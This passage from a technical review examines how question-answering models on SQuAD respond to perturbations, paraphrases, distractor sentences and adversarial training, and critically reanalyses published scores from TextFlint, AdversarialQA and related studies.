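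Gui and colleagues report F1 scores for PerturbAnswer and ModifyPos on the same ten models as before.

| Model | PerturbAnswer, before | PerturbAnswer, after | ModifyPos, before | ModifyPos, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.50 | 63.76 | 78.09 | 77.52 |
| BiDAF+ | 78.24 | 64.55 | 78.91 | 76.72 |
| DrQA | 79.52 | 64.85 | 80.20 | 78.67 |
| R-Net | 79.87 | 66.13 | 80.56 | 78.96 |
| FusionNet | 81.44 | 67.49 | 82.01 | 80.38 |
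| QANet | 79.45 | 67.36 | 79.98 | 79.79 |
| BERT | 87.13 | 75.40 | 87.68 | 87.25 |
| ALBERT-V2 | 91.26 | 80.52 | 91.76 | 90.82 |
| XLNet | 89.45 | 80.15 | 89.81 | 88.94 |
| DistilBERT | 87.04 | 74.92 | 87.56 | 86.69 |
| Average | 83.09 | 70.51 | 83.65 | 82.57 |

### PerturbAnswer: synonyms in the answer sentence

TextFlint's documentation illustrates PerturbAnswer with a sentence about Super Bowl 50. In the original, the Denver Broncos defeat the National Football Conference champion Carolina Panthers "to earn their third Super Bowl title". The altered version changes "champion" to "champ" and "their third Super Bowl title" to "their 3rd Super Bowl rubric".

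These swaps fit a helper function in TextFlint's code that takes synonyms from WordNet, so PerturbAnswer probably uses it. The function handles adjectives and singular common nouns but skips names, verbs and plurals, which would explain why "Broncos" and "defeated" are unchanged. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. The function combines the single-word synonyms from all the senses into one list, and the program picks the first one that isn't already in the sentence. Neither step checks which sense the sentence uses. For example, "title" can mean a championship or the heading of a law, and "rubric" is a synonym only in the second sense.

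Gui and colleagues interpret the 12.6-point average drop as a failure to find answers in unfamiliar wording, even when the meaning is unchanged. Their own example doesn't fully support this. Suppose the question is "Which team earned its third title in Super Bowl 50?" A reader of the altered sentence can reasonably be expected to recognise "3rd" as "third", but must also guess that "rubric", which means a heading, is a mistake for "title". Most people would manage that, so the example is still valid in Jia and Liang's sense. But its meaning has changed, and a model that fails on it may handle synonyms well and fail only because of the wrong word.

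#### How much of the drop could come from broken questions

PerturbAnswer may damage some sentences so badly that nobody could answer the question. Gui and colleagues give no human score for this test, but we can estimate a rough upper limit on the effect of unanswerable questions from their table. On average, the models lose 15% of their original F1. If they failed only on the unanswerable questions, they would all lose about the same share, but XLNet loses 10% and DrQA 18%. Assuming unanswerable questions lower every model's F1 by the same share, they could account for a loss of up to about 10%, which is XLNet's entire loss. The other third of the average loss would be real oversensitivity, because it would come from questions that XLNet can still answer after the change and weaker models can't.

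Exact match falls from 74.66 to 58.06, a larger drop than in F1, whereas under AddSentDiverse F1 falls further. Models therefore often seem to find the right place in the text but start or end the answer at the wrong word.

### PerturbQuestion: two automatic ways to reword a question

By default, TextFlint's PerturbQuestion uses back-translation, which translates the question into another language and then back into English. This can turn "held" into "take place" without changing the question's meaning. The method goes wrong when a translation is inaccurate or the other language lacks a distinction found in English. Finnish, for example, has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so "Who taught her?" could come back as "Who taught him?" If the passage mentions a man and a woman, the new question may have a different answer.

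The other option is masked-word substitution, in which the program hides part of the question and a language model trained to fill such gaps suggests a replacement. The replacement has to fit the gap but doesn't have to keep the original meaning. Gui and colleagues illustrate the general method with the sentence "This is a good history lesson", in which "story" and "data set" are both acceptable replacements for "history lesson". In "Where was Super Bowl 50 held?", "played" and "announced" would both fit in place of "held", but "announced" would change which event the question is about.

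Swapping a word for another of the same part of speech does little harm in some language tasks, such as labeling parts of speech, where "data set" works as well as "history lesson". But a reading comprehension question has to keep its meaning, and PerturbQuestion's code doesn't compare the new question with the old one. Gui and colleagues' paper has no SQuAD scores for this rule, so the closest evidence comes from studies in which people checked the paraphrases.

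### Question paraphrases that people checked

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, trained a neural network to reword a question using a suggested word or phrase from a large paraphrase database. They kept only rewordings that scored above 0.95 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and showed 3,000 of these to crowdworkers, with two workers judging each one. The workers judged 78.1% of them equivalent to the original, so people rejected many paraphrases that had passed a strict automatic filter. PerturbQuestion has no such filter.

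Gan and Ng put a paraphrase in their test set only if both workers accepted its meaning, and used at most one per original question. This left 1,062 questions. They also wrote by hand a second set of 56 paraphrases meant to mislead.

| Model | F1, original questions | F1, checked paraphrases | F1, originals of the 56 | F1, misleading paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
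| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

The checked paraphrases lowered each model's score by 2 to 3 points. Some errors come from tiny changes in wording. One model correctly answered "flattened" when asked what "was happening to" subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe, but wrongly answered "growth" when asked what "was going on with" them.

For the misleading set, Gan and Ng looked in the passage for a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, then rewrote the question using words that appear near the wrong answer. One passage mentions that *Doctor Who* episodes "have been televised since 1963" and that the series was filmed for HDTV from 2009. The original question asks in what year the show began being shown in HDTV, and the model answers 2009. When the question becomes "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the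 model answers 1963.

BERT loses 3 points when questions are reworded with words from a paraphrase database, and 26 when the new words come from text beside a wrong answer. Jia and Liang's distractors exploit the same weakness. The loss seems to depend less on how many words a paraphrase changes than on where else in the passage the new words occur. The 26-point loss is not typical of rewording, though, because Gan and Ng chose questions with a plausible wrong answer nearby. Their set also has only 56 questions, so each one changes the score by almost 2 points.

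### Back-translating a whole passage

In *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023) applied back-translation to whole SQuAD passages, using twelve languages in turn. They kept a passage if it still contained the reference answers to at least one question. RoBERTa-large's F1 fell from 94.0 to 92.5 with Spanish as the intermediate language, and from 95.3 to 76.1 with Hindi.

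The model was the same each time, so the difference must come mainly from the translations. Some languages may produce more varied paraphrases, and some produce more errors. To find out how often the model was at fault, Wu and colleagues sampled 247 questions that RoBERTa had answered correctly on the original passage and wrongly on a paraphrase. A person could still answer only 53 of them correctly from the paraphrase, so almost four in five of these failures are not evidence against the model.

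Some of the fair examples are also harder than the originals. One passage reports that the president of Harvard, Joseph Willard, died "a year later, in 1804". In the back-translated version, another professor died in 1803, Willard died a year later, and a battle over their successors "broke out in 1804". When asked when Willard died, the reader now has to work out 1804 from the date of the other death. RoBERTa answered 1803, but this error isn't purely a reaction to new wording, because the paraphrase also made the question require more reasoning.

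Wu and colleagues built a final test set of 158 questions, on which five other models lost between 42% and 50% of their F1. These figures greatly overestimate the general effect of paraphrasing, because RoBERTa-large had already failed on every question. Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to select examples that a person could still answer, but only 69% of those it accepted in trials were suitable. At that rate, about 49 of the 158 questions may be unfair. When they read 50 of the errors, they also found a few cases where the meaning had changed or the model's answer was arguably correct.

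PerturbQuestion back-translates a single question, so a translation mistake is less likely than with a whole passage. But a mistake is more serious in a question, because nothing else in the example shows what the question originally meant.

### ModifyPos: moving one sentence

According to the description in TextFlint's code, ModifyPos changes the position of the sentence that contains the answer. It does this by moving the first sentence without an answer. If that sentence opens the passage, the program moves it to the end; otherwise, it moves it to the start.

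If a passage has five sentences and the answer is in the third, the opening sentence moves to the end, so the answer is then in the second sentence. If the answer were in the first sentence, the second would move ahead of it. In both cases, the answer sentence moves by only one place.

The published code also seems to contain a mistake. When it compares a sentence's position with the answer's, it treats every sentence as if it started at the first word of the passage. This causes problems only when the answer is in the opening sentence, as it is for about a third of SQuAD's development questions. The program may then delete the wrong words, or find nothing to move and drop the question. The 2021 scores may come from a different version of the code, so it is unclear whether the mistake affected them.

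Under ModifyPos, average F1 falls from 83.65 to 82.57, and no model loses more than 2.2 points. Gui and colleagues conclude that such models are insensitive to the position of the answer.

A shift of one sentence is weak evidence for that. The average could also hide a preference for early sentences. The answer moves one place closer to the start for about two thirds of the questions, which would help a model with this preference, and should move one place further away for the rest, which would hurt it. These gains and losses could largely cancel out, so counting how many individual answers changed in each direction would be more informative than the net change.

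Even the one-point drop may have little to do with position, because the sentence moved to the end often names the person later pronouns refer to.

### Models trained on answers in one position

A more direct test is to train a model only on questions whose answers are in the same part of the passage. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained models on only the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answers are in the first sentence, then tested them on the whole development set.

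| Model and training questions | F1, answer in first sentence | F1, answer elsewhere | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, first-sentence answers only | 72.91 | 4.34 | 27.92 |
| BERT, first-sentence answers only | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| XLNet, first-sentence answers only | 87.24 | 16.77 | 45.27 |
| BERT, all of SQuAD | 88.68 | 88.61 | 88.63 |

BERT scored 85.06 after training on a random sample of the same size, so a lack of training data doesn't explain these results. The biased BERT had learned that answers come at the start, and it almost always failed when they didn't. XLNet did slightly better, perhaps because it represents the distance between words instead of giving each word a fixed position.

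In another experiment, Ko and colleagues kept the questions but shuffled the sentences of each training passage, so the answers appeared in different places. BERT's F1 rose from 37.48 to 81.90. BERT can therefore learn from the same questions as long as it can't rely on position to find the answers.

Shuffling isn't a good general remedy, because a model can't learn to combine sentences if their order is scrambled. Ko and colleagues also tried giving the model the position pattern during training, so that it had less reason to learn it. For each word *i* in the passage, let $p_i$ be the model's probability that the answer starts there, and $b_i$ the probability based only on where answers usually occur. Training uses a combination of the two:

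$$\hat{p}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p_i + g(X)\,\log b_i\big)$$

The weight *g*(*X*) depends on the example and is learned with the rest of the model. The same method applies to the end of the answer. At test time the model uses only $p_i$, which excludes whatever $b_i$ accounted for. This raised the biased BERT's score to 81.64 without changing its training passages.

These experiments show that Gui and colleagues' claim depends on the training data. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scores almost the same on answers in the first sentence as on answers elsewhere, which supports the claim better than ModifyPos does. But SQuAD's answers are spread through the passage, so position is a poor guide to them. The same model becomes extremely sensitive to position when the training answers are not spread out.

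### Spelling and typing errors

TextFlint can also alter single characters, using rules that apply to many language tasks. One rule inserts common misspellings, such as "difinately", and another changes letters at random, so that "Ireland" may become "Irland". A third imitates typing slips ("worf" for "word"), and a fourth imitates scanning errors ("l1ke" for "like"). People can usually read through such mistakes. Gui and colleagues found that common misspellings lowered average F1 from 91.28 to 77.73 in named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text, but they report no scores for character errors in reading comprehension. The effect could be quite different there, because a question about a long passage may not depend on the misspelt word, whereas in named entity recognition that word may be the name the system has to find. In extractive reading comprehension, a model copies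 its answer from the passage, so if the error is inside the answer, the model may copy "Irland" and lose points for not matching "Ireland".

### Real edits from Wikipedia

Rule-made edits can be unlike anything a reader would encounter. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) instead took edits from the revision history of the Wikipedia articles that SQuAD uses. They compared consecutive versions of each article and collected edited paragraphs that were longer than 500 characters both before and after the edit. If the earlier version of a paragraph matched a SQuAD passage, they replaced the passage with the later version. They left the questions unchanged and kept only those whose reference answers all still appeared in the text.

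Sixteen versions of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models lost between 0.2% and 1.0% of their F1 on SQuAD 1.1. The table compares these losses with those from rule-based and machine-generated rewording, using relative losses because Wu and colleagues report their results that way.

| Change | Model | Share of F1 lost | Human check of meaning or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerturbAnswer (Gui and colleagues) | BERT | 13.5% | No human answers reported |
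| Checked question paraphrases (Gan and Ng) | BERT | 3.5% | Every question |
| Passage back-translated through Spanish (Wu and colleagues, 2023) | RoBERTa-large | 1.6% | Sample of failures |
| Passage back-translated through Hindi (Wu and colleagues, 2023) | RoBERTa-large | 20.1% | Sample of failures |
| Wikipedia edits (Wu and colleagues, 2025) | BERT, four versions | 0.2% to 0.9% | Sample of failures on SQuAD 2.0 |
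| Wikipedia edits (Wu and colleagues, 2025) | RoBERTa-large | 0.3% | Sample of failures on SQuAD 2.0 |

PerturbAnswer always changes the answer sentence, while a Wikipedia edit may change some other part of the paragraph. Wu and colleagues compared two groups of 384 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset that adds questions with no answer in the passage. In the first group, at least one model had answered each question correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. In the second, every model had answered correctly both times. Among the answerable questions, the edit had changed the answer sentence in 65.5% of the first group and 28.5% of the second. Changing that sentence, as PerturbAnswer does, is therefore a sensible choice for a test meant to find failures.

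Most questions survive an edit, so about 30% of edits probably change the answer sentence. If those edits caused all of the largest BERT loss, 0.9%, the loss on the affected questions would be about 3%. That is close to what Gan and Ng found for checked question paraphrases and, as a rough comparison, less than a quarter of the loss from PerturbAnswer. Rewording by people seems to lower BERT's score by a few per cent when it affects the relevant sentence. The rest of PerturbAnswer's drop could come from wrong synonyms such as "rubric", or from replacing more words in the sentence than an editor normally would.

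#### Which edits cause failures, and whether they are fair

Where an edit was made mattered more to whether models failed than what kind of edit it was. Wu and colleagues labelled each edit by its apparent purpose, such as copy editing, adding detail or vandalism, and found a similar mix of purposes whether or not models failed. Copy editing appeared in over 40% of the failures, mainly because it is common and often changes the answer sentence. Vandalism sometimes helped a model answer correctly. The amount of text changed was also almost unrelated to failure.

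Human annotators then checked 210 of the edited passages on which a model had newly failed. They judged 86% valid, whereas only 21% of sampled failures were fair after back-translation. The samples came from different models and versions of SQuAD, but the large gap suggests that human edits are much less likely to ruin a question. However, a test made from human edits finds fewer failures.

#### Larger drops on selected questions and other datasets

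Wu and colleagues also report much larger losses, which should be read more cautiously. They searched for SQuAD 1.1 questions that BERT-like models failed after an edit, then tested newer language models on the 234 questions they found. GPT-4o's responses contained the right answer for 93.2% of these questions before the edits and 85.9% after. The drop shows that some of the same edits also mislead a much stronger model, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary edits do so, because the questions were chosen for their difficulty.

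Wu and colleagues also edited passages from other datasets, without first selecting for failures. Thirteen language models lost an average of 11% to 13% on the three parts of AdversarialQA, and 22% on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. Some of the edited questions may not be valid, because Wu and colleagues had people check only the SQuAD 2.0 failures. If the reader has to combine several facts, finding the answer still in the passage is weaker evidence that the question works. For example, an edit could remove the clue that identifies the artist in a question about her marriage but leave her husband's name in the passage. In DROP, correcting one number could change the right answer to a sum.

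## Training on adversarial examples: what a higher score then means

If a model fails on altered passages, researchers can add similar passages to its training data, and its score usually recovers. The model may then be reading more carefully, or it may only have learned to recognise the alteration. Researchers can check by changing details of the attack that wouldn't matter to a careful reader and testing the model again.

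### What BiDAF learned from distractor sentences

Jia and Liang trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original SQuAD training examples together with altered ones, and another on the originals alone. Generating and correcting a distractor sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they ran only the automatic steps of AddSent and left the errors in the generated sentences.

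They then built AddSentMod, a variant of AddSent that puts the distractor at the start of the passage instead of the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person's name.

| Test (F1) | BiDAF trained on SQuAD | BiDAF trained on SQuAD and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

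The BiDAF that had never seen a distractor finds the two attacks equally hard, so the 31-point difference for the retrained one must come from what it learned. If *f* is the model trained on ordinary data and *f′* the retrained one, the share of the gap that retraining closes is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Adv}(f') - \mathrm{Adv}(f)}{\mathrm{Acc}(f) - \mathrm{Adv}(f)}$$

Retraining BiDAF on altered passages recovered 87% of the F1 score it had lost on AddSent, but only 12% of the loss on AddSentMod, which puts the added sentence at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers. Jia and Liang suspected that BiDAF had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. That is much easier to learn than checking whether a sentence is about the right person and year, and it works on almost every altered training passage. Bad grammar can't have been the main clue, because crowdworkers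 had corrected the sentences in the AddSent test and the retrained model still avoided them.

### Varying the distractors

Wang and Bansal argued that the training data was at fault. They tested their original AddSentDiverse, which places distractors at random positions and varies the fake answers, on a stronger version of BiDAF that also uses ELMo, a set of pre-trained word representations. Distractors made up 20% of the training data.

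| Test (F1) | Trained on SQuAD | SQuAD and AddSent | SQuAD and AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| AddSent (distractor last) | 42.5 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Distractor first | 41.5 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| Distractor at a random place | 40.5 | 59.0 | 76.0 |
| AddSentMod | 42.0 | 46.9 | 77.1 |

Training on AddSent closes 88% of the gap on AddSent and 11% on AddSentMod, which closely reproduces Jia and Liang's result. Training on AddSentDiverse closes 82% of the gap on both and lowers the score on ordinary questions by about one point.

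The table also shows the effect of each shortcut separately. The AddSent-trained model's score drops 28 points when the distractor is moved to the front and another 5 when the fake answers are changed, so the model relied mostly on the distractor's position. When the distractor was placed at random, 77% of this model's errors were answers taken from the distractor.

In another experiment, Wang and Bansal varied only the position of the training distractors. A model trained with them at the start scored 79.8 when the test distractor was also at the start, but 60.2 when it was at the end. Training with them in the middle gave about 74 in both cases, almost as good as random placement. A model can identify the first or last sentence of a passage by position alone more easily than one in the middle.

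Wang and Bansal's 36.5-point gain on AddSent comes partly from signals that tell the model when a word in the question or passage has a synonym or antonym in the other. The varied training data accounts for 34.5 points. They say the signals improve robustness only in combination with adversarial training, but their AddSent scores don't support this, since the signals add 2.2 points without adversarial training and 2.0 with it. The signals do seem to recover the one point that the model loses on ordinary questions after adversarial training. As with KAR, part of the benefit may be specific to AddSent, because the signals come from WordNet.

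About 64% of the final model's remaining errors on AddSent were on questions it had also missed without a distractor. In another third, the model took its answer from the distractor, though a few of those distractors actually answered the question.

### Added text of other kinds

Wang and Bansal's tests all use sentences made by AddSent's rules, as does their training data. Their results therefore show that a model can learn to reject such sentences wherever they appear, but not that it can handle other misleading text. Liu and colleagues tested this on five kinds of added text, three of which they built themselves:

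- AddAny strings drawn from a wider vocabulary, including words from the passage.
- A copy of the answer sentence with the answer deleted.
- A negated answer sentence with a fake answer, in the style of "I do not like this movie" for "I like this book".

They also tried a defence that needs no handwritten rules. They inserted ten-word strings from their gradient search between sentences in training passages and retrained the model on those passages. They then repeated the search against the retrained model, for up to five rounds. The scores below are for BERT-base.

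| Test (F1) | SQuAD only | With AddSentDiverse | With searched strings | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 88.4 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| AddSent | 49.9 | 80.4 | 57.2 | 81.7 |
| AddAny | 47.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| AddAny, wider vocabulary | 52.8 | 61.2 | 70.7 | 70.0 |
| Answer sentence without its answer | 74.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Negated answer sentence | 69.9 | 73.5 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

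Training on AddSentDiverse closes 79% of BERT-base's gap on AddSent and 91% on AddAny, whose strings also contain words from the question, but only 18% to 24% on the other three tests. Across the study's four models, it raises scores on those three tests by an average of 1.7 points. QANet's scores fall on all three, and it also loses 2.6 points on ordinary questions.

Training on the searched strings works better on the wider-vocabulary test but closes only 19% of the gap on AddSent. Each kind of training therefore works best against text that resembles its own examples. Training on both gives the highest average, though BERT-base still loses 18 points on the wider-vocabulary test.

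"Adversarial training" can also mean a technique that adds no text. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the technique shifts these numbers slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to answer correctly anyway. When Yang and colleagues applied a version of this to BERT-large, its score rose from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent and from 91.4 to 92.4 on ordinary questions. The training removed about 6% of the errors on AddSent and 12% of those on ordinary questions, so Yang and colleagues attribute the higher AddSent score to better reading in general, not to added robustness.

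*Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a larger gain of about 5% F1 on AddSent and AddOneSent for RoBERTa-base, and about 1% more from a refined version. Both gains are far below the 24 to 31 points that AddSentDiverse adds on AddSent in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Slightly changing the numbers that represent a word is very different from adding a sentence about the wrong person, so a large gain would have been surprising.

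### Training on questions that people wrote to defeat a model

AdversarialQA has no fixed position or list of fake answers for a model to learn. Bartolo and colleagues trained models on 10,000 questions from each of its three sets and compared them with models trained on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives RoBERTa's F1, averaged over ten runs.

| Training questions | SQuAD | $D_{\text{BiDAF}}$ | $D_{\text{BERT}}$ | $D_{\text{RoBERTa}}$ |
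|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| $D_{\text{BiDAF}}$ | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| $D_{\text{BERT}}$ | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| $D_{\text{RoBERTa}}$ | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on questions written to defeat BiDAF raises RoBERTa's score on the RoBERTa set from 22.1 to 39.9, almost as much as training on questions written to defeat RoBERTa itself. A copy retrained on all of SQuAD scores only 26.7. Training data collected against an old model can therefore still be useful for a newer one.

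When RoBERTa is trained on adversarial examples, its score on ordinary questions falls from 82.8 to 72.1 as the model in the loop gets stronger. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that stronger models lead to questions less like those typical of SQuAD, or that RoBERTa has trouble learning from questions designed to make it fail.

Adding the whole SQuAD training set prevents this drop in the SQuAD score. RoBERTa then scores between 86.5 and 86.7 on SQuAD, whichever adversarial set it also trains on, compared with 86.3 when it trains on SQuAD alone. Its score on the RoBERTa set rises to between 42.4 and 45.9.

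Bartolo and colleagues also tested the models trained on 10,000 questions on DROP and Natural Questions. On DROP, RoBERTa scored 39.4 after training on SQuAD questions and 55.4 after training on the BiDAF set. On Natural Questions, whose questions were not written to defeat a model, it scored 62.8 and 66.9 respectively. The scores from SQuAD training varied by about 3 points between runs, so the gain on Natural Questions is not very certain. The gain on DROP is clearer but less general, because DROP's questions also had to defeat BiDAF.

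### A randomised comparison with ordinary questions

Some of the gain on AdversarialQA could come from learning how Bartolo's workers phrase questions. Kaushik and colleagues could control for this because their randomised trial included a group who wrote questions without a model.

For each passage with at least one question that fooled BERT, they counted the questions that did. They then drew the same number at random from all the questions the BERT group had written on that passage, and again from those written by the group without a model. This gave three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, matched passage by passage. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, both alone and combined with 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, with ten runs apiece.

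Most of the gain from training on adversarial questions comes from seeing crowdworkers' questions on these passages, whether or not anyone was trying to fool a model. RoBERTa trained only on Natural Questions scores 16.7 F1 on test questions that fooled BERT. It scores 71.2 when trained only on questions that fooled BERT, and 65.3 when trained only on the control questions, which were written without a model. The control questions therefore produce almost nine tenths of the gain.

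The next table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores on AdversarialQA's validation questions and on twelve other reading datasets. The last column is a simple average of the published scores.

| Training questions | $D_{\text{BiDAF}}$ | $D_{\text{BERT}}$ | $D_{\text{RoBERTa}}$ | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 40.0 | 20.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Written to fool BERT, random sample | 48.0 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 42.6 |
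| Written to fool BERT, successful only | 46.3 | 30.2 | 21.9 | 38.0 |
| Natural Questions only | 37.9 | 26.5 | 15.7 | 46.6 |
| Natural Questions and written without a model | 43.4 | 26.6 | 16.1 | 47.7 |
| Natural Questions and random sample | 50.6 | 35.7 | 24.6 | 47.0 |
| Natural Questions and successful only | 49.6 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 42.2 |

Compared with training on questions written without a model, training on questions that fooled BERT raises RoBERTa's scores on AdversarialQA by 6 to 10 points but lowers its average on the other datasets by 6 points. The losses are larger when BERT is trained. BERT did significantly better on nine of the twelve datasets when trained on questions written without a model, by more than 10 points on six of them. Training on the questions that fooled BERT also improved BERT's results on AdversarialQA much less than RoBERTa's, and lowered its score on the BiDAF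 set.

DROP is the main exception. RoBERTa scores 34.1 on it after training on questions that BERT answered incorrectly and 24.4 after training on questions written without a model. This agrees with Bartolo and colleagues' result and suggests that training on adversarial questions mainly improves a model's performance on other adversarial questions.

Most of the harm seems to come from discarding the questions that BERT answered correctly. Few of the remaining questions are about dates, for example. Training RoBERTa on a random sample of the same workers' questions gives nearly all the benefit on AdversarialQA, and its average score on the other datasets is only about a point lower than after training on questions written without a model. AdversarialQA keeps only questions that the model answered incorrectly, so these results suggest that the discarded ones would have been useful for training.

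Adding ordinary data doesn't fully solve the problem either. RoBERTa averages 46.6 on the twelve datasets when trained on Natural Questions alone, and 42.2 when the questions that fooled BERT are added. Its exact match on held-out questions from its original dataset falls only from 73.5 to 72.6. So although Bartolo and colleagues found that full SQuAD data restores the SQuAD score, the model may still do worse on other kinds of text.

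Kaushik's trial is better evidence than Bartolo's comparison on the wider question of whether training on adversarial questions makes a model more robust. The trial assigned workers at random and covered twelve other datasets instead of two. However, its passages are only the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, and they came from Natural Questions, which is also one of the twelve datasets.

### Fine-tuning on a few examples as a diagnostic

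Training on adversarial examples can also help explain why a model failed. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed taking a model trained on ordinary data and training it a little further (fine-tuning it) on a small number of examples from the harder test. They then measured its score on held-out questions from both the ordinary data and the harder test.

If the model now does well on both the ordinary and the harder test, it was able to learn what the harder test requires, and its original training data probably lacked suitable examples. If neither score changes, the model itself probably has a limitation that a few examples can't fix. If the ordinary score falls, the two datasets reward different behaviour, and the cause needs further investigation.

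"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" applies its method to several tests of whether one sentence follows from another. One test appends the pointless phrase "and true is true" to the second sentence. Fine-tuning on 100 examples from this test closed more than 90% of the gap between one model's ordinary score and its score on the test, without harming the ordinary score, so that failure came from what the training data lacked. Fine-tuning barely helped with misspelt words, even when the model could read individual letters, which points to a limit of the model.

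On a test of numerical reasoning, the same model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but its ordinary score fell substantially. The model probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples. In 35% of the test's examples, the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those have the same correct label. Three simple rules are enough to score above 80%.

Training BiDAF on 400 Adversarial SQuAD examples closed more than 60% of the gap between its ordinary and adversarial scores, but its performance on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 7%. QANet showed the same trend. Liu, Schwartz and Smith think the models learned that the distractor always comes last. Ignoring the last sentence would improve the adversarial score but hurt the ordinary one, because some ordinary answers are in that sentence.

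The ordinary score doesn't have to fall this much. Jia and Liang's BiDAF lost less than a point because its training data still included the original passages, in which the last sentence sometimes holds the answer. The 7% loss may therefore come from fine-tuning only on altered passages, rather than from a conflict between ignoring distractors and answering ordinary questions.

The same BiDAF model also exposes a weakness in the diagnostic. It scored 75.1 on ordinary questions and 70.4 on AddSent but 39.2 on AddSentMod, so it had not learned the skill. The first two scores alone would have suggested that it had, and that it had previously lacked only suitable training examples. The diagnostic is therefore more convincing with a third test that keeps the difficulty but changes the incidental pattern.

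*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) notes that the 2019 analysis dealt mostly with sentence pairs and gave only limited insight into question answering. It examines question answering in more depth and uses the harder examples to improve models as well as to diagnose them.

#### Applying the diagnostic to AdversarialQA

Bartolo and colleagues' results allow a rough version of the same analysis, though they trained on 30,000 adversarial questions instead of a few hundred. Training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets closes 55% of the gap between RoBERTa and people on the RoBERTa set, and 64% of the gap between BERT and people on the BERT set. Neither model's SQuAD score drops.

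Bartolo and colleagues interpret the steady SQuAD score as a sign that the adversarial questions expose weaknesses inherent in the models. The part of the gap that closes after training on adversarial examples is, by Liu, Schwartz and Smith's reasoning, evidence of missing training data instead. Only the rest of the gap could reflect a limit of the models, and more data might reduce that too.

BiDAF is a better candidate for such a limit. The same training raises its F1 on the BiDAF set only from 21.3 to 27.0, which closes about 10% of the gap between its score and human performance. When trained only on 10,000 questions from that set, it scores 11.6 there, lower than the 15.7 it gets after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. But BiDAF also learns more slowly than BERT from ordinary questions, scoring 54.3 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 of them, compared with BERT's 82.7. Its trouble with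 adversarial questions may therefore come partly from its lack of large-scale pre-training.

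## Language models that answer from a prompt

Most of the models discussed so far learned the task from thousands of SQuAD questions. A large language model such as GPT-3.5 can attempt the same questions without that training. The user puts the passage and the question in a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model writes an answer.

Held-out SQuAD questions are in-distribution for a BERT model trained on SQuAD, but GPT-3.5 has no comparable training set. It was trained on a very large body of text that OpenAI has not listed, which may contain no SQuAD questions, some of them, or the test questions with their answers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar the test questions are to that text, so GPT-3.5's ordinary SQuAD score can't be assumed to measure in-distribution performance.

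### Scoring answers in free text

A model trained on SQuAD picks a start word and an end word in the passage, so its answer is always an excerpt and usually short. A prompted model can write a full sentence, and the extra words lower both its EM and F1 scores.

One SQuAD question asks "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France?" and the reference answer is "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". If a model writes "The Virgin Mary allegedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858", the scorer drops "the" and counts ten words, three of which are in the reference. Precision is 3/10 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.46, and exact match (EM) is 0. The wrong answer "Saint Peter" would score an F1 of 0.40, almost as much, because it shares the word "Saint" with the reference.

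In general, if the reference has *r* words and a correct answer contains all of them plus *k* others, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{2r + k}$$

Extra words in an answer lower its F1 score most when the reference is short. For example, "He moved to Prague" scores 0.4 against the reference "Prague". Under the rule that Bartolo and colleagues used to collect AdversarialQA, a worker who got that reply would have counted as defeating the model, even though the reply is correct.

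Long answers also shrink the drop that a robustness test measures. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions before an alteration and 60% after it, and its wrong answers score 0. If its correct answers are the ideal length, its F1 falls from 90 to 60, or 30 points. If each correct answer scores only 0.46 because it is too long, F1 falls from 41.4 to 27.6, or about 14 points. The model loses a third of its score in both cases, so relative losses are safer to compare, as long as the alteration doesn't change how much the model writes.

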